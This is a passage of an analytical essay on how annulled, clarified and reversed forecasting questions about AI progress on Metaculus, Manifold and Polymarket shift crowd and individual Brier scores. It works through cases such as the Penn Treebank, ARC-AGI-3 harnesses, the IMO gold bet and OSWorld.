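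Metaculus' 2021 question *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* asked about results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, by the end of 2024. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. A score of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The 18 forecasters had a median of 19.95 and put three quarters of their probability below 20.37.

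OpenAI reported a score of 20.5 for GPT-3 in 2020. Language models improved enormously over the next four years, but their developers switched to other tests. If nobody published a better comparable score in that time, strict resolution would give 20.5, wrongly implying that models had not improved since GPT-3. Annulment would be a sensible response to a benchmark that people had stopped using, and the missing result would not show whether models had gained the capability.

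A question can also depend on an announcement that an official body may never make. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and its 31 forecasters put the chance at 90%. The threshold matched one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above that size. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The loss of this source may explain the annulment, but the date of the annulment isn't established, so it may have come first.

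The two rules probably give different answers here. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had exceeded the threshold by early 2025, which supports Yes if the author wanted to know how much computing power went into AI models. But the literal answer is No without an official finding by the US government, and a research group's estimate doesn't count as one. A forecast of 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is Yes and 0.81 if it is No.

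The last of these questions, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), covered several years in turn, and 126 people took part. Metaculus resolved 2024 as No and 2025 as Yes, but annulled 2026. It dates the annulment to 21 October 2025, ten weeks before 1 January 2026, so the state of open-source AI on that day can't have influenced the decision directly, although developments during 2025 could have. The earlier answers don't show how 2026 would have resolved, because they differ from each other and the answer depends on what counts as "frontier".

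### Clear results that could still break a question

Two measurements from 2026 show how this can happen even when nobody disputes the facts. Neither is known to have led to an annulment.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the same model, published on the same day in September, that differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

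A question on whether an AI system will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 would resolve Yes with one harness and No with the other, and the same is true of any threshold between 63% and 99%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The 99.9% score is better for judging what an AI company can achieve with its own equipment. A question written before the foundation offered two harnesses would probably not specify which score counted.

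The other example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard the figures as robust. A question that resolves according to "METR's estimate" needs a single figure. If its threshold lies between the lowest and highest of the three, the answer depends on which figure is used, and the administrators would have to choose one or annul the question.

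Good drafting can prevent some annulments. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) was about the first-prize winner in a competition on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark. Its terms named a column of the official leaderboard, set resolution for after the organisers announced the winners, and covered disqualification and postponement. The question resolved normally. Tying it to a prize helped because the organisers had to settle on one winner and one score anyway.

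### Faults in the wording

Three other annulled questions have weaknesses in their titles. Metaculus' *Will ChatGPT-like bots accurately describe their own reward mechanisms before 2025?* attracted 96 forecasters, and the crowd's forecast ended at 50%. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding some answers over others. A bot that recited a textbook account of such training might satisfy a literal reading of the question. If the author wanted evidence that a bot has knowledge of its own training, nobody outside the company could check the bot's description, because developers don't publish every detail. The crowd's Brier score would be 0.25 whether the question resolved yes or no.

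Metaculus' *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems* was about whether AI systems that emulate humans would have to reveal that they are AI. It had 213 forecasters and a final forecast of 23%. The title names no country. Since 2019, a California law had required some bots to identify themselves, but only when they were used to sell things or influence votes. The European Union adopted a broader requirement in 2024, but scheduled it to take effect in 2026. A strict resolution could therefore be Yes because of California's narrow law, while an author who meant a general requirement in force across a country would expect No. The crowd's Brier score would be 0.59 for Yes and 0.05 for No.

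The clearest sign of bad drafting is in Metaculus' *How many people will step down of OpenAI's Executives*, which asked about departures before the "next meeting (10/10)". Its 21 forecasters gave a 41% chance to a result below zero. The number of resignations can't be negative, so either the forecasters misunderstood the answer scale or it had no sensible way to enter "nobody". The title also doesn't give the year or identify the meeting. None of these problems involves AI capability, and working out how the question would have resolved would require deciding who counts as an executive.

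### Sorting the causes

The table gives the likeliest cause of each annulment. A dash means that no date or figure is available.

| Question | Opened | Annulled | Forecasters | Last forecast | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks delivery | 10 Jan 2025 | 30 Jan 2025 | 1,298 | 75.1% | Capability in an unforeseen form, or drafting error |
| AI better than humans at Metaculus | – | – | 185 | August 2032 | Drafting error |
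| Altman and Brockman's team | 21 Nov 2023 | 29 Nov 2023 | – | – | Vanished premise |
| Chinese model and GPT-4 | 18 Mar 2023 | 7 Sep 2025 | 64 | 26 May 2025 | Changed benchmark |
| Open-source frontier model, 2026 | 10 Oct 2023 | 21 Oct 2025 | 126 | – | Unclear |
| 10²⁶ operations | 15 Feb 2024 | – | 31 | 90% | Missing data source |
| Penn Treebank | 24 Sep 2021 | – | 18 | 19.95 | Changed benchmark |
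| Reward mechanisms | – | – | 96 | 50% | Drafting error |
| Disclosure laws | – | – | 213 | 23% | Drafting error |
| OpenAI departures | – | – | 21 | 0.11 people | Drafting error |

"Changed benchmark" loosely covers two different problems, since MMLU and the Penn Treebank both stayed the same. Testing conditions varied for MMLU, and developers lost interest in the Penn Treebank. Both cases could also count as drafting errors, because a more careful question writer could have specified the testing conditions or named a replacement benchmark. Only the Altman–Brockman question failed for a reason that better wording could hardly have prevented, short of an exit clause.

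Unexpected advances in AI are a good explanation for only one of these ten annulments, that of the Starbucks question, and its cause is unconfirmed. Several of the other questions could have failed without any new AI capability. But the ten aren't a random sample, and annulled questions with large audiences or odd titles are easier to find, so their proportions can't be applied to AI questions in general.

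The counterfactuals also don't show that annulment made the crowd's track record look better. Three of the Yes/No questions had a final forecast clearly on one side of 50%. In all three, the crowd was right if the question is resolved as its author intended, and wrong if it is read narrowly or literally. Perhaps forecasters were answering the question they thought the author meant. But the pattern deserves some suspicion, because anyone who reconstructs an author's intent after the event already knows what the crowd predicted, and may lean toward a reading that matches it.

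## What do clarifications and reversed resolutions do to scores?

A clarification or reversal changes a question's meaning or resolution but, unlike an annulment, keeps the question in the record, so every forecast on it still counts. An analyst who looks only for missing questions won't notice these changes.

### Scoring old forecasts against a new meaning

For example, one version of the flight question asks about "an official booking service provided by the airline". Anna forecasts 10% because she has a plug-in in mind, and Ben forecasts 80% because he counts the airline's public website. Ben asks the administrators, who announce that the website does count, and Anna moves to 80% the same day. A browsing agent makes its first booking in the last days of December, and the question resolves Yes.

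If Anna's old forecast stood for a share *t* of the year, her average Brier score is

*t* × 0.81 + (1 − *t*) × 0.04

The table also shows her score on Metaculus's Baseline scale.

| Date of the clarification | Anna's Brier score | Anna's Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | 0.10 | +43 |
| End of June | 0.43 | −82 |
| End of November | 0.75 | −207 |

Ben scores 0.04 and +68 in every row. Anna's 10% may have been an excellent estimate of the chance of a plug-in, but the platform scores it as an estimate of something she thought the question excluded. Because scores are averaged over time, an early clarification is fairly harmless to her, while a late one is almost as bad as none. If the administrators had instead said that only plug-ins count, the months Ben spent at 80% would have worsened his scores.

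Anna can't avoid a loss by withdrawing from the question, because Metaculus forecasters who withdraw keep the scores they have already earned. In Metaculus's example, Bailey forecasts 60% for the first three days of a five-day question that resolves Yes, then withdraws. Bailey keeps +15 Baseline points for those three days and gets zero for the last two. If Anna withdrew at the end of June, she would finish on about −116, which is worse than the −82 she gets by staying and changing her forecast.

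The clarification also affects people who read the question correctly from the start. Peer scores sum to zero, so other forecasters gain the points Anna loses. The crowd's forecast may also jump on the day of the announcement, and someone looking at the graph later could easily mistake the jump for a response to news about chatbots.

### Replacing a published answer

Reversing a resolution changes the score for the whole period the question was open. If someone held a constant forecast *p*, changing the answer from No to Yes improves their Brier score by 2*p* − 1. The score improves by 0.60 for a forecast of 80%, worsens by 0.60 for a forecast of 20%, and stays the same for a forecast of 50%. On the Baseline scale, the forecaster at 80% gains 200 points.

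The platform's average moves much less. Suppose a platform has 100 questions with an average Brier score of 0.150, and one of them, which the crowd had at 80%, has wrongly resolved No. Correcting it to Yes brings the average to 0.144, and annulling it brings the average to 0.145. The two remedies have almost the same effect on the crowd's average but very different effects on individual forecasters. For a forecaster who said 20%, a reversal changes the question's score from 0.04 to 0.64, while an annulment removes it. Forecasters who said 80% get credit for being right only if the platform reverses the resolution.

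### When Metaculus will change a question or its answer

Metaculus's rules on clarification are mostly meant to protect people in Anna's position. Administrators may clarify an open question, but they first consider fairness to forecasters, because significantly changing the question's meaning can damage scores. They think a clarification is most appropriate if the question hasn't been open long, if its criteria contradict each other, or if the clarification adds missing detail without substantially changing the meaning. In many other cases they have to leave the question unscored.

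The first of these conditions fits the table above. In January, the administrators could clarify the flight question with little harm to anyone. In November, they would have to either give Anna eleven months of bad scores or annul the question, unless they could show that her reading was never reasonable.

The third condition is harder to apply. Saying that a public website counts as an official booking service adds detail, but it completely changes the question's meaning for Anna. Whether a clarification is substantial depends on how many people had read the question as she did, and administrators can only guess that number from the comments and forecasts.

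Metaculus resolves questions by their resolution criteria and treats the background section as context. If the two conflict, Metaculus follows the criteria, so a forecaster who disputes a question's meaning would have little success citing the background section.

Metaculus's higher standard of evidence for late complaints also covers complaints about published resolutions. It applies only if nobody raised the problem while the question was open, because people who complain later usually know which ruling would help them. A short comment posted early therefore protects a forecaster from the higher standard, even if the administrators don't act on it at the time.

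Metaculus may reverse a resolution, which it calls re-resolution, if it discovers that the answer was wrong given the information available at the time. People can disagree about how this rule applies to new evidence. In the Benchmark B example, an archived leaderboard turned up two months after the question resolved No. The administrators made an error if the archive was already public and they missed it, but their answer was reasonable given the information available if the archive's owner published it only afterwards.

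A question's author can avoid this problem by stating in the criteria when the resolution would be reversed. Metaculus gives the example of an election question that resolves on the initial call and changes if the final results differ. Forecasters then get their scores quickly, and the record still shows the correct answer.

### Disputes before and after the payout

Polymarket does most of its checking before the payout. According to Polymarket Guide, if a market's rules allow it to resolve on a consensus of credible reporting, the result stands even if the official source later contradicts it. A Polymarket market that resolved on a mistaken election call could therefore keep the wrong result, while Metaculus would change the result of a question with a re-resolution clause.

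If traders challenge a proposed answer twice, the dispute goes to holders of the UMA token, and an answer needs 65% of the vote to win. If 60% vote for "too early", which is one of the options, and 40% for Yes, there is another round, and according to the Guide the vote will then probably shift to Yes. The Guide adds that one large holder can decide the result by switching sides and make it look like a consensus.

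Some traders look for technical grounds to challenge a proposal, a practice the Guide calls "dispute hunting". For example, someone might object that the official source hasn't posted a result everyone already knows. These disputes take time and don't necessarily change the answer. But a strict check is useful when early results are unreliable, as in motor races, where officials may impose penalties afterwards.

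On Manifold, the creator usually clarifies the question, sometimes in the comments. The market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Its creator admitted to not being clear enough and explained that the aim was to keep the model from getting information about the problems before the test. Traders who read only the title and description could miss this explanation. Even after the payout, Manifold can undo a resolution that breaks its guidelines.

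### What counts as an Olympiad gold?

The best-documented AI dispute on Manifold began with a bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In February 2022, Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) recorded the probabilities they gave for an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025, which were 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* used their exchange as its criteria and would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

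Christiano and Yudkowsky had forecast slightly different events. Christiano required an AI built before the Olympiad it entered. Yudkowsky had written about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which could include a newer model tested on the problems afterwards.

This difference started to matter about five months before the July 2025 Olympiad, when one trader proposed testing o3-mini, a recent OpenAI model, on the 2024 problems. The trader argued that a gold-medal score should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model hadn't seen them. Eric Neyman, another trader, replied that the result couldn't count because the model hadn't existed before the 2024 contest. Manifold shows a purchase of 10,000 units of play money on No during the argument, and another of 5,000 on Yes that moved the price from 81% to 82%. Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad and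 expected Yudkowsky to agree.

By 12 July the price had fallen to 45%. Christiano's ruling closed one route to Yes, but it was not the only reason for the fall. Time was also running out, and leading language models had scored below 5% on the American contest that helps select Olympiad contestants.

By then, the page had a much longer clarification, evidently by Christiano. It required an AI built before 15 July 2025 to solve enough problems, with no partial credit, within 4.5 hours on each of the two days. A company could grade its own system if its conclusion looked defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. If the grading was seriously uncertain, he would settle the question at his own probability that the answers deserved gold.

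Adding this much detail to a question that had been open for over three years would be risky, at least under Metaculus's rules. But most of it filled gaps without changing the main condition, and it was added before anyone knew the result. Traders with money at stake could adjust their positions, though they couldn't recover losses on trades based on a different reading of the question.

The event then settled most of the argument. OpenAI announced a gold-level result on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* put Manifold's price at around 40% before the news, and a commenter under Christiano's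 original post said it jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The second commenter doubted that OpenAI's result yet met the bet's standards.

Google's certified result makes Yes the natural answer under Christiano's ruling, assuming its system was complete before the contest, but the main market's final settlement isn't established. Manifold also ran a version that used sweepstakes cash, which people could exchange for money, and marked it N/A on 9 December without explanation. Manifold had been closing down its sweepstakes, so the N/A may have nothing to do with the Olympiad, and counting it as a failure of wording could be a mistake.

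Traders had also complained that the criteria favoured Yes, since only one of the two men had to concede. One trader decided not to bet because the resolution might depend on whether two people considered a test fair. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* avoided much of this trouble by requiring a result on the 2025 problems within a month of the contest.

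The original bet shows how a difference in a question's meaning can change the credit forecasters get. Christiano had proposed giving Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold. This would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. Christiano later said he would probably have forecast 10% for the looser version, which allowed attempts until the end of 2025. The ratio would then be 1.6, or 0.68 bits, so about a third of Yudkowsky's credit would have come from comparing forecasts of two slightly different events.

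They had also discussed whether an AI would solve the hardest problem, and Christiano gave that less than a 4% chance. Neither system solved problem six, so he was right about that. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls the outcome of the bet "not super clear cut" for this reason, although the Manifold market depended on the gold medal.

Polymarket had a market with a similar title but narrower sources for resolving it. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of trades in that market, shows about $1 million in volume and 929 traders. An AI had to win either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize, according to those projects' own websites. Yudkowsky had complained years earlier that the Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began. Neither OpenAI's experimental model nor Google's was public by then.

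In the latest trades Struct lists, Yes sold for a tenth of a cent, which strongly suggests that the market was heading for No. If Manifold settled Yes and Polymarket No, someone who had forecast 80% on both would score 0.04 on Manifold and 0.64 on Polymarket. This gap would arise without any clarification or reversal, and both answers could be correct.

### A benchmark that changed halfway

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* depended on a benchmark that changed during 2025. OSWorld tests how well AI systems use a computer, and that year its owners stopped reporting scores on the original test and moved to a revised one, OSWorld-Verified. The market's answer came from AI Digest, which had included OSWorld in a forecasting survey.

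The scores moved in different directions, so adding a fixed number of points won't convert a new score into an old one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% on the original test to almost 36% on the revised one. An OpenAI agent fell from 36% to about 31% when allowed 100 steps.

A trader asked Eli Lifland, who was answering questions about the resolution, whether the revised scores should count. Lifland said the market should use the best estimate of the score on the original test. He planned to ask the benchmark's authors for that score, and if they didn't have it, he would use his best guess or resolve the market N/A.

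Later, at least one trader believed that OSWorld-Verified did count. In January 2026 a trader asked the moderators to use AI Digest's official figure of 72.5%, and on 17 January the market resolved to the range 70–80%, which had been trading at 83%. It isn't established whether AI Digest had adjusted that figure to match the original test. If it was a score on the revised test, traders who had relied on Lifland's comment were forecasting a different quantity from the one used to resolve the market.

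The criteria had named AI Digest as the source from the beginning, which was already a sound argument for using its figure. The trouble came from a comment that read like a promise of an estimate or an N/A resolution. A dated note in the description about which version counted and whether Lifland's plan still applied would have helped people who arrived later.

None of these markets is known to have had its resolution reversed, and it isn't established whether any platform has reversed a published answer to an AI question.

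### Mistakes that nobody disputes

A platform can correct an error only if someone finds it and cares enough to complain. The Manifold Olympiad market had about 2,900 traders, and some of them read its rules closely, as did one of the men who made the original bet. The OSWorld market had 34 traders. Errors on small questions may therefore be more likely to go uncorrected, though this is an inference from incentives and not a measured effect.

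It could still matter for a track record. Suppose a platform has 200 popular questions and 800 obscure ones, and its crowd puts 90% on the correct answer every time. The platform initially resolves 2.5% of each group incorrectly, or five popular questions and 20 obscure ones. After complaints, it corrects four of the popular errors but only five of the obscure ones.

| Questions | Errors left | True Brier score | Published Brier score |
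|---|---|---|---|
| 200 popular | 1 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 800 obscure | 15 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

Forecasters were equally good on both groups, but an analyst could easily conclude that they do better on questions that attract a crowd.

Corrections may also favour the majority on a popular question. If the crowd is at 90% and the question wrongly resolves No, most forecasters lose points and have a reason to object, whereas if it wrongly resolves Yes, most gain points and only a few have a reason to check the resolution.

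If a crowd gives 1,000 popular questions a 90% chance of Yes, and 900 should resolve Yes, its true average Brier score is 0.09. If the platform wrongly resolves 2% of the Yes questions and 2% of the No questions, it records 18 Yeses as No and two Noes as Yes, and the average worsens to 0.103. Correcting the 18 errors that worsened the crowd's score, but not the two that improved it, brings the average to 0.088. The record is then more accurate, but the crowd's score is slightly better than it should be.

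Polymarket Guide gives some examples of uneven scrutiny, though not enough to show how common it is. Two markets, one on a motor race and one on New York's Democratic primary, allowed resolution by credible reporting. Traders disputed the race result, and the voters who decide disputes insisted on official confirmation, but nobody disputed the primary result. In another market, people disagreed about whether a cryptocurrency token had "launched" when its developers deployed it without an announcement. Nobody filed a dispute, so the voters never had to decide what the word meant.

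An uncontested answer can affect other questions. When Polymarket has a separate market for each possible winner of an event, voters may treat the markets that resolved without a challenge as evidence that it wasn't too early to resolve the rest. A trader who objects to the timing may therefore have to dispute every market at once, which the Guide says can become unmanageable.

More attention doesn't guarantee a better resolution, because large stakes also attract people who want a favourable ruling, and they may be more persistent than those who want a correct one. To find out whether obscure questions contain more errors, an analyst would need to recheck a random sample of resolutions, including undisputed ones.

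## How common is annulment, and how far could it have moved published AI track records?

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They work at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and quote the figure to show that questions written by their own AI system fail less often. They don't give a source for the figure or define it, so it is unclear whether it covers all Metaculus questions or only the Yes/No ones, and whether it includes Ambiguous resolutions and the conditional questions that Metaculus annuls by design.

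### Four per cent or eight?

FutureSearch's own rate is better documented. In autumn 2025 its AI agents drafted 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles, and filters for quality, ambiguity and duplication cut them to 1,499. All were due to resolve by the end of December. An expert forecaster later resolved a random 100 by hand and found three that needed annulling. One relied on a data series that was stopped by a US government shutdown, and the other two relied on sources that didn't publish the required figures.

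Bosse and colleagues estimate the system's annulment rate at 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Their estimate is above the 3% observed in the sample because they start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one annulled question and one sound question to the sample (4 out of 102). The interval includes Metaculus's rate of 8%, so a hundred questions are too few to show that the system does better than Metaculus.

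The rate also depends on who resolves the questions. FutureSearch's automated resolver annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%, including just one of the three that the expert would have annulled. It used three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to settle disagreements. Opus made all five annulments. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A low annulment rate can therefore mean that the questions were sound or that the resolver accepted weak evidence.

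Metaculus has published one easily interpreted count, from the second quarter of 2025, when it gave ten professional forecasters 100 questions and annulled four. FutureSearch's method gives an interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for that rate, so this sample can't distinguish a 4% rate from an 8% rate either. The 100 questions were randomly selected from a larger tournament for AI forecasting bots. Metaculus reports 348 questions for that tournament, but this total excludes the annulled ones.

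A later round, in early 2026, had 297 scored questions. Metaculus also mentions a total of 327 without explaining the difference. If all 30 missing questions were annulled, the annulment rate would be 9%, but some may be missing for other reasons.

All these questions were open only briefly, and a question that stays open for years has more time to lose its data source. But two of FutureSearch's three faults were present when the system wrote the questions, so waiting longer wouldn't have produced more of them. If only failures like the shutdown accumulate, at 1% a quarter, they would affect about 4% of questions after a year and 18% after five years. A single case is a very weak basis for the 1%, but the calculation shows why a rate from three-month questions may not apply to long-range ones.

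The measured annulment rate also depends on the date of the count, because annulment can end a question long before it could have resolved. The Starbucks question lasted less than three weeks, while many others in the same contest ran until the end of the year. An analyst who looked only at finished questions in February 2025 would have greatly overestimated the annulment rate. Some questions have practically no end date. The question of when an AI program would beat humans at Metaculus forecasts opened in April 2021, and Metaculus had scheduled it to close at the end of 2299.

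### No rate for AI alone

None of these figures is specific to AI. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into twelve topics, including court cases, hurricanes and the war in Gaza, but AI wasn't one of them. Metaculus's tournaments included AI questions among many on other subjects, such as politics and sport, but Metaculus doesn't give the topics of the four questions it annulled.

The closest thing to an annulment rate for AI questions comes from a survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the survey had five questions on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk ratings, one on AI companies' revenue and one on public concern. AI Digest resolved ten of the eleven and marked one N/A, a rate of 9%. By FutureSearch's method, however, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to nearly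 40%.

One LessWrong commenter guessed that a third of Metaculus's AI questions and two thirds of Manifold's are significantly ambiguous, meaning that the ambiguity shifts the commenter's own forecast by more than ten percentage points. These guesses aren't based on a count. They also aren't estimates of annulment, because an ambiguous question can still resolve normally if events don't fall near the ambiguous case.

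Benchmarks and products change quickly, so AI questions may be annulled more often than others. To find out, an analyst would need to know how many AI questions a platform annulled and how many it resolved over the same period. For Metaculus, only the number resolved is available, and only up to 2023.

### Metaculus's 64 AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus analysed its record on every resolved question in its AI categories. On the 64 Yes/No questions, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207 over the questions' lifetimes. The Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and moves the result further from 50%, scored 0.182. Metaculus left unresolved questions out of the calculation and didn't say how many it had annulled.

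If the 8% rate applied, there would be about six annulled questions in addition to the 64. The forecasts on them are unknown, but the average over all 70 questions would be between 0.189, if all six scored 0, and 0.275, if all six scored 1. That range includes 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast.

The average would reach the top of that range only if forecasters had been certain and wrong on all six questions. For the average to rise to 0.25, the score for guessing, the six would have to average 0.71, which is the score for an 84% forecast of something that doesn't happen. If the crowd had put 75% on one answer each time, the overall average would be 0.195 if it was right on all six and 0.237 if it was wrong on all six. Annulment is therefore unlikely to have hidden a record no better than guessing, but it could have made a mediocre record look noticeably better.

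The gap between the two aggregates is also fairly secure. The Metaculus Prediction led by 0.025 on 64 questions. To lose that lead, it would have had to score about 0.27 worse than the Community Prediction on each of the six. That would happen if, for example, the Metaculus Prediction was 91% and the Community Prediction 75% on every one, and all six resolved No.

Choosing a different set of resolved questions changed the score as much as annulment would in the bad case. After someone reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the Community Prediction on AI, Metaculus replied that the figure came from only a small subset of its AI questions. Expanding the set improved the score by 0.03, though the forecasts and outcomes stayed the same.

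Metaculus also scored 88 questions with numerical or date answers. It used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of all the Yes/No forecasts implied by a range, such as "the answer will be below 50" and "the answer will be below 60". The Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. An 8% annulment rate would imply eight annulled questions. Even the worst possible score on all eight would have raised the Community Prediction's average only to 0.171, so the numerical record is much harder to overturn than the Yes/No record.

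### Adding the Starbucks question back

The 2025 ACX contest is easier to examine because the crowd's forecast on at least one annulled question is known. According to Entropic Thoughts, a blog by one of the contestants, the community's Brier score was 0.17 over the 32 resolved Yes/No questions. Its last forecast on the Starbucks question, 75.1%, would have scored 0.062 for Yes or 0.564 for No. Adding it gives:

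- Yes: (32 × 0.17 + 0.062) / 33 = 0.167
- No: (32 × 0.17 + 0.564) / 33 = 0.182

Annulling the question made the community's record look slightly worse if browsing agents should have counted as a way of ordering coffee, and 0.012 better if they shouldn't have.

Entropic Thoughts gives scores to two decimal places, so the published average of 0.17 could be from 0.165 to 0.175. With the Starbucks question added, the average could be from 0.162 to 0.172 if the question had resolved Yes, and from 0.177 to 0.187 if it had resolved No. The rounding hardly affects the size of the shift, because it changes the averages with and without the question by almost the same amount.

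Metaculus annulled the Starbucks question two days before its scoring time, and the forecast might have moved before then. A final forecast between 65% and 85% would have given an average score of 0.166 to 0.169 if the question had resolved Yes, and 0.178 to 0.187 if it had resolved No. It also isn't clear when Entropic Thoughts measured the community's forecasts on the other 32 questions. If it used a later date for those, the community had more information on them than on the Starbucks question.

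The contest had 36 questions, so three others are missing from the count of 32. They may have had numerical answers, or Metaculus may have left them unscored. If all three were Yes/No questions with unknown forecasts, the community's average over the 36 could have been anywhere from 0.153 to 0.250.

The annulment could have affected individual contestants' scores more than the crowd's. On Metaculus, half of the forecasts on the Starbucks question lay between 60% and 90%. If the question had resolved No, a contestant who averaged 0.21 on the other 32 questions, as the writer of Entropic Thoughts did, would have finished on 0.215 with a forecast of 60% and 0.228 with a forecast of 90%. If it had resolved Yes, those scores would have been 0.208 and 0.204. The annulment therefore removed a gap that could have favored either forecast. It couldn't have changed whether the writer beat the crowd,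 because the crowd would still have had the better average even if the writer had forecast the Starbucks question perfectly and the crowd had been wrong.

### The persuasion question in the 2025 survey

Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey lists the median forecast for every question, including the one marked N/A. The survey had 421 participants, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings by the end of 2025.

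| Risk rating | Median forecast of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | N/A | 0.36 if Yes, 0.16 if No |

The three resolved questions average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout. Including the annulled persuasion question would bring the average to 0.28 if it had resolved Yes, or 0.23 if it had resolved No. With so few questions, annulling one can change whether the forecasters appear better or worse than that baseline.

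Under a strict reading, the persuasion question would probably have resolved No, because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and never raised it to high. Resolving it by intent would require somebody to judge whether the year's models had become more persuasive by OpenAI's old standard. The median forecasts implied about 1.6 rises among the three resolved questions, and there were three. Counting persuasion as a No would make the year look less surprising, with three rises against about two expected.

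*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that OpenAI's new framework replaced the entire old one, not just the persuasion category, and had three tracked categories instead of four. The other three questions therefore also referred to ratings from an outdated document. A stricter resolver could have annulled all four, leaving no record on risk. Epoch AI instead applied the old definition of "high" to the biological rating, quoting it and concluding that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met it.

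The benchmark questions involved similar judgments. The final figure for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, came from only five of its seven tasks. For OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark that changed during the year, Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The question was not annulled, so an analyst counting only N/As would have missed the revision.

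### Forty-two missing questions

The largest gap between questions asked and questions resolved is in a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The other 42 (38%) were not all annulled, because some had horizons of more than six years and hadn't finished. Prieto doesn't say how many.

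Metaculus' tournament page, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), describes rounds of about 30 short-term, 30 medium-term and 30 long-term questions. If all the long-term questions were still open in June 2023, at most about a dozen of the 42 would remain unexplained. This is only a rough estimate, because the rounds total about 90 questions and Prieto counted 111.

The possible effect on the record depends on how many of the missing questions were ambiguous. Prieto reports that about 70% of the forecasts (about 48 of 69) beat one that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range. If all 42 missing questions were ambiguous, the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 81%. If only twelve were ambiguous and the rest don't belong in the record yet, the range narrows to between 59% and 74%.

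The still-open questions probably distort the results less than the ambiguous ones. Fast progress can't make a question about the best benchmark score on a fixed date resolve early, so we can infer little about its answer from the fact that it was still open in 2023. Prieto also found no sign that accuracy depended on the time between a question's close and its resolution, though the comparison was mainly between waits of under a year and waits of about two years.

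Ambiguous benchmark questions could matter more. Prieto's main finding was that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. On an abandoned benchmark like the Penn Treebank, strict resolution makes forecasters who expected further progress appear to have overestimated it. If Metaculus dropped such questions, underestimation would look more common than it would under strict resolution. Resolving them by intent could easily make it look more common still.

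### Comparing the shifts with chance

A track record also depends on luck, since the same forecasts would have scored differently if a few close questions had resolved the other way. Metaculus tested this on its 64 AI questions by simulating outcomes as if every forecast had given the true probability. Even then, the crowd's score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

Bosse and colleagues' results allow an estimate of the size of this effect for other records. The most accurate model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.134 on the full set of questions, with a 95% interval from 0.123 to 0.146. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 for a single question's score. The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 gives 0.16. If the standard deviation is roughly 0.2, the standard error of an average over *n* questions is about 0.2/√*n*.

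| Record | Questions scored | Published score | If the annulled forecasts were right | If they were wrong | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
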